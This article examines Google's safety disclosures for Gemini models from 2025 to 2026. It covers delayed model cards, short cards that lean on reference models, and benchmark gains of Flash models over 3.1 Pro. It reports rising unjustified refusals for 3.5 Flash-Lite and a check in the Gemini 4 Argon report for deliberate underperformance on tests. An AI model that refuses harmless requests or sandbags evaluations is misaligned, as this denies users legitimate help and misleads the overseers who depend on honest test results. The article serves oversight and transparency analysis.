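- At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.
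- After a G7 meeting in October 2023, Google agreed to follow a voluntary code that asks companies to report the capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses of advanced AI systems.
- In Seoul in May 2024, Google promised public transparency about its safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It also promised to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, play in assessing its models.

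A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested it.

Nolan and Kahn thought the White House pledge almost certainly covered 2.5 Pro. But none of the passages they quote sets a deadline, so the charge against Google depends on whether a public preview counts as a release and how long a company may reasonably wait. A long wait defeats much of the purpose of disclosure, because people use the model before they can read about its risks.

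Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's release. The card was six pages long, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as part of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or was now withholding the results until a model was open to all users. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version of the 2.5 family was fully available.

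In the April card, Google also promised regular, separate reports on dangerous capabilities, including one "coming soon". Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, an AI policy group, was sceptical. According to the technology news site Dataconomy, he pointed out that Google's last such report dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced that February.

Google then filled many of the gaps. The fuller version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card, updated on 9 May, contains the results on severe risks that Flash-Lite's card relies on. The technical report followed on 17 June, the same day as the Flash-Lite preview. In its abstract, Google names 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash but not 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the report has no safety scores for Flash-Lite. Google had said it would publish a detailed report "once per model family", so Flash-Lite's own short card remained the main public source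 on its safety.

Bankston had raised a similar concern, that the policy would leave out versions of a model fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Google has not described Flash-Lite as a fine-tuned version of Pro, but a report on the whole family may likewise not cover how each model behaves.

### Which complaints apply to Flash-Lite?

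Woodside's objection to the 2.5 Flash card applies most directly to the Flash-Lite card. The 2.5 Flash card showed more policy violations for that model than for 2.0 Flash, on both text and images. Woodside told TechCrunch that 2.5 Flash followed instructions better but also broke policies more, and that Google gave little detail about the violations beyond saying they were not severe. Without that detail, he said, independent analysts can't tell whether there is a problem. Google DeepMind gave the same explanation in the Flash-Lite card, again without examples or counts.

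The missing violation rates also led at least one outside account to misstate the Flash results. *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the model as producing "4.1% more unsafe text". Google's figure was a change in percentage points, so the relative increase was larger by an unknown amount.

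The complaint about late publication is harder to apply to Flash-Lite, because the July card has the same date as the model's general release and Google had already published at least one earlier version. The White House pledge doesn't cover Flash-Lite, because the model was well below the state of the art. The G7 code is worded more loosely. Flash-Lite's card describes capabilities, limitations and intended uses, as recommended in the code, but it has no section on inappropriate uses.

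Google DeepMind was also fairly open about Flash-Lite's regressions. It reported them separately for each mode, which showed a difference between the two modes that a single average would have hidden.

### The case for short cards

There are good reasons to write less about a small model. If it is weaker than a model the company has already tested, it probably adds little risk of severe harm, and readers may learn little from a second full set of tests. Much of the detail is also available elsewhere, as Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier safety* page that its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards summarise them. Short cards are also quicker to produce, which matters because late publication is one of the main complaints.

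Some competitors published less. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI planned no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Flash-Lite's card is reasonably informative by comparison.

The argument for a short card is stronger for dangerous capabilities than for everyday behaviour, because tests of Pro can't show how often Flash-Lite breaks the content policies or refuses harmless requests. The need to be brief also doesn't explain the most important omissions, since Google could have added the violation rates and the number of prompts to the existing safety table with a few more figures per row.

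### The Gemini 3 cards

Google DeepMind said its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published in November, contained more essential information than earlier cards, particularly about training data, distribution and intended uses. The cards for the smaller Gemini 3 models leave much of this to other documents. The Gemini 3 Flash card refers readers to the 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data, known limitations, safety policies and more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) follow the same pattern.

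| Model and card date | Reference model | Google's reason for relying on it | Extra tests for severe risks | Headings with only a pointer to another card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash-Lite, July 2025 | 2.5 Pro Preview | New model is less capable | None reported | 0 |
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | 3 Pro | New model is less capable | None reported | 9 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite, March 2026 | 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | New model is less capable | None reported | 8 |
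| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No meaningful new abilities in the FSF's risk areas | Cyber | 10 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite, July 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No meaningful new abilities in the FSF's risk areas | None reported | 9 |

In all four Gemini 3 cards, Google concludes that the smaller model is unlikely to reach any CCL. The March comparison is a little stronger than the earlier ones because Google used results for 3.1 Pro in Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer. In May, Google addressed a weakness in the 2.5 Flash-Lite card by disclosing that earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed the cyber alert threshold and by running additional cyber tests on 3.5 Flash, which stayed below the CCL. The 3.5 Flash-Lite card mentions neither the alert nor any extra tests.

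The pointers save space but can be tedious to follow. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for the architecture, and they then have to go through the cards for 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to reach the one for 3 Pro. The 2.5 Flash-Lite card is easier to use in this respect because it lists the content policies and describes the training data itself.

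Copied text has also introduced mistakes. A footnote in the 3.1 Flash-Lite card still describes changes to "the 2.5 Flash-Lite model card". Another footnote gives Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline for tone, but the table above it gives 2.5 Flash-Lite, so a reader can't be certain which is right.

In the later cards' safety tables, Google DeepMind also replaced the instruction-following test with one for unjustified refusals, which more directly measures what it says it was trying to reduce. On this test, 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 14.41 points less often than 2.5 Flash-Lite, with slightly fewer text violations. For 3.5 Flash-Lite, text violations fell by 8.14 points, but unjustified refusals rose by 5.32. Google DeepMind says this model is more likely to refuse on sensitive topics. The later cards still give only changes, not actual rates, and each has a single column of results, whereas the 2.5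 Flash-Lite card had one for each mode.

Google also revises cards without listing the changes. The first version of the 3.5 Flash-Lite card gave March 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. In the second, Google DeepMind warned that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, and added that it had recently strengthened its safeguards for severe risks. In the third, it added video reasoning to the intended uses. All three versions are dated only "Published: July 2026". A developer who read the first one could easily have overestimated how current the model's knowledge was.

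### Flash models catch up with Pro

In May 2026, Google stopped describing its new Flash models as "less capable" than the reference model, and its benchmark scores may explain the change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) includes scores for 3.1 Pro, which can be compared with those in the 3.5 Flash-Lite card from the same month.

| Benchmark | 3.1 Pro | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
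|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 54.2% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (coding in a terminal) | 73.8% | 31.0% | 54.0% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 42.6% | 22.0% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 76.2% | 54.3% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| MRCR v2, 128k (long inputs) | 84.9% | 60.1% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 91.8% |

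3.1 Flash-Lite was clearly weaker than 3.1 Pro and did worse on all nine results that can be compared using the July cards. 3.5 Flash-Lite is still weaker overall, with worse results on seven of the nine, but it matched 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro and beat it on a test of knowledge work. A year earlier, 2.5 Flash-Lite was far behind 2.5 Pro on coding.

The larger Flash models overtook 3.1 Pro on most of Google's published benchmarks. In its card, 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on ten of 13 results and lost on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) and the shorter of two long-input tests. 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten results in its card, but Google DeepMind had left out Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, so this may partly reflect the choice of tests.

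Google DeepMind nevertheless called 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model" in the 3.6 Flash card. It acknowledged that 3.6 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but said it had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the FSF's risk areas. One of those areas is machine learning research, and 3.6 Flash led 3.1 Pro by 21 points on MLE-Bench. That looks like a material increase in a closely related skill, and the card contains no test results that would explain why Google thought otherwise. The lead doesn't show that 3.6 Flash was near a CCL, because speeding up AI progress as a whole takes much more than doing well on engineering tasks. Google's argument is much stronger on cyberattacks because of the extra tests of 3.6 Flash.

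Google's release schedule made this problem more likely. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reported that Google had released 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash since May, but that 3.5 Pro, expected in June, had not appeared by early September. Google had reportedly discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. With no newer Pro model to test, Google kept using 3.1 Pro, whose card dates from February, as the reference for models released up to July.

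### Direct tests of a Flash model

In August 2026, Google changed course and ran a full set of severe-risk tests on a Flash model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no CCL but crossed the alert thresholds for CBRN and cyberattacks. In the CBRN tests, some experts got accurate, usable information from the model for every stage of both test scenarios. Google placed the model below the CCL because its average scores were modest and it gave some details only when experts steered it. Google also published a separate report on the results.

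The CBRN alert for 3.7 Flash shows why it is useful to test each model directly. The cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash mention only a cyber alert among earlier Gemini 3 models. Google built 3.7 Flash from 3.6 Flash, which it had released a month earlier without reporting any CBRN tests of that model. The published results don't show whether 3.6 Flash was well below the CBRN alert threshold or had also crossed it. 3.7 Flash also did better than 3.1 Pro, the old reference model, on situational awareness, one of Google's own tests for severe risks, so by then a Flash model had overtaken 3.1 Pro on more than general benchmarks.

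For 3.8 Flash, released on 2 September, Google went back to relying on another model, 3.7 Flash. That is a closer match than 3.1 Pro, because Google built 3.8 Flash from 3.7 Flash and the two are only three weeks apart. But 3.8 Flash is generally stronger, so the conclusion depends on Google's judgement that the improvements don't affect severe risks. The card gives no separate results to support that judgement, even though 3.7 Flash had already crossed two alert thresholds.

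Google returned to larger models in the autumn with Gemini 4 Argon. It gave a small group of cybersecurity partners access on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and opened the model to developers and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more detailed than a model card and includes sections on independent external testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. Google could rely on this report in shorter cards for cheaper Gemini 4 models, such as the model Kavukcuoglu announced in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* on 12 November, as long as those models are weaker than Argon in the areas Google tested.
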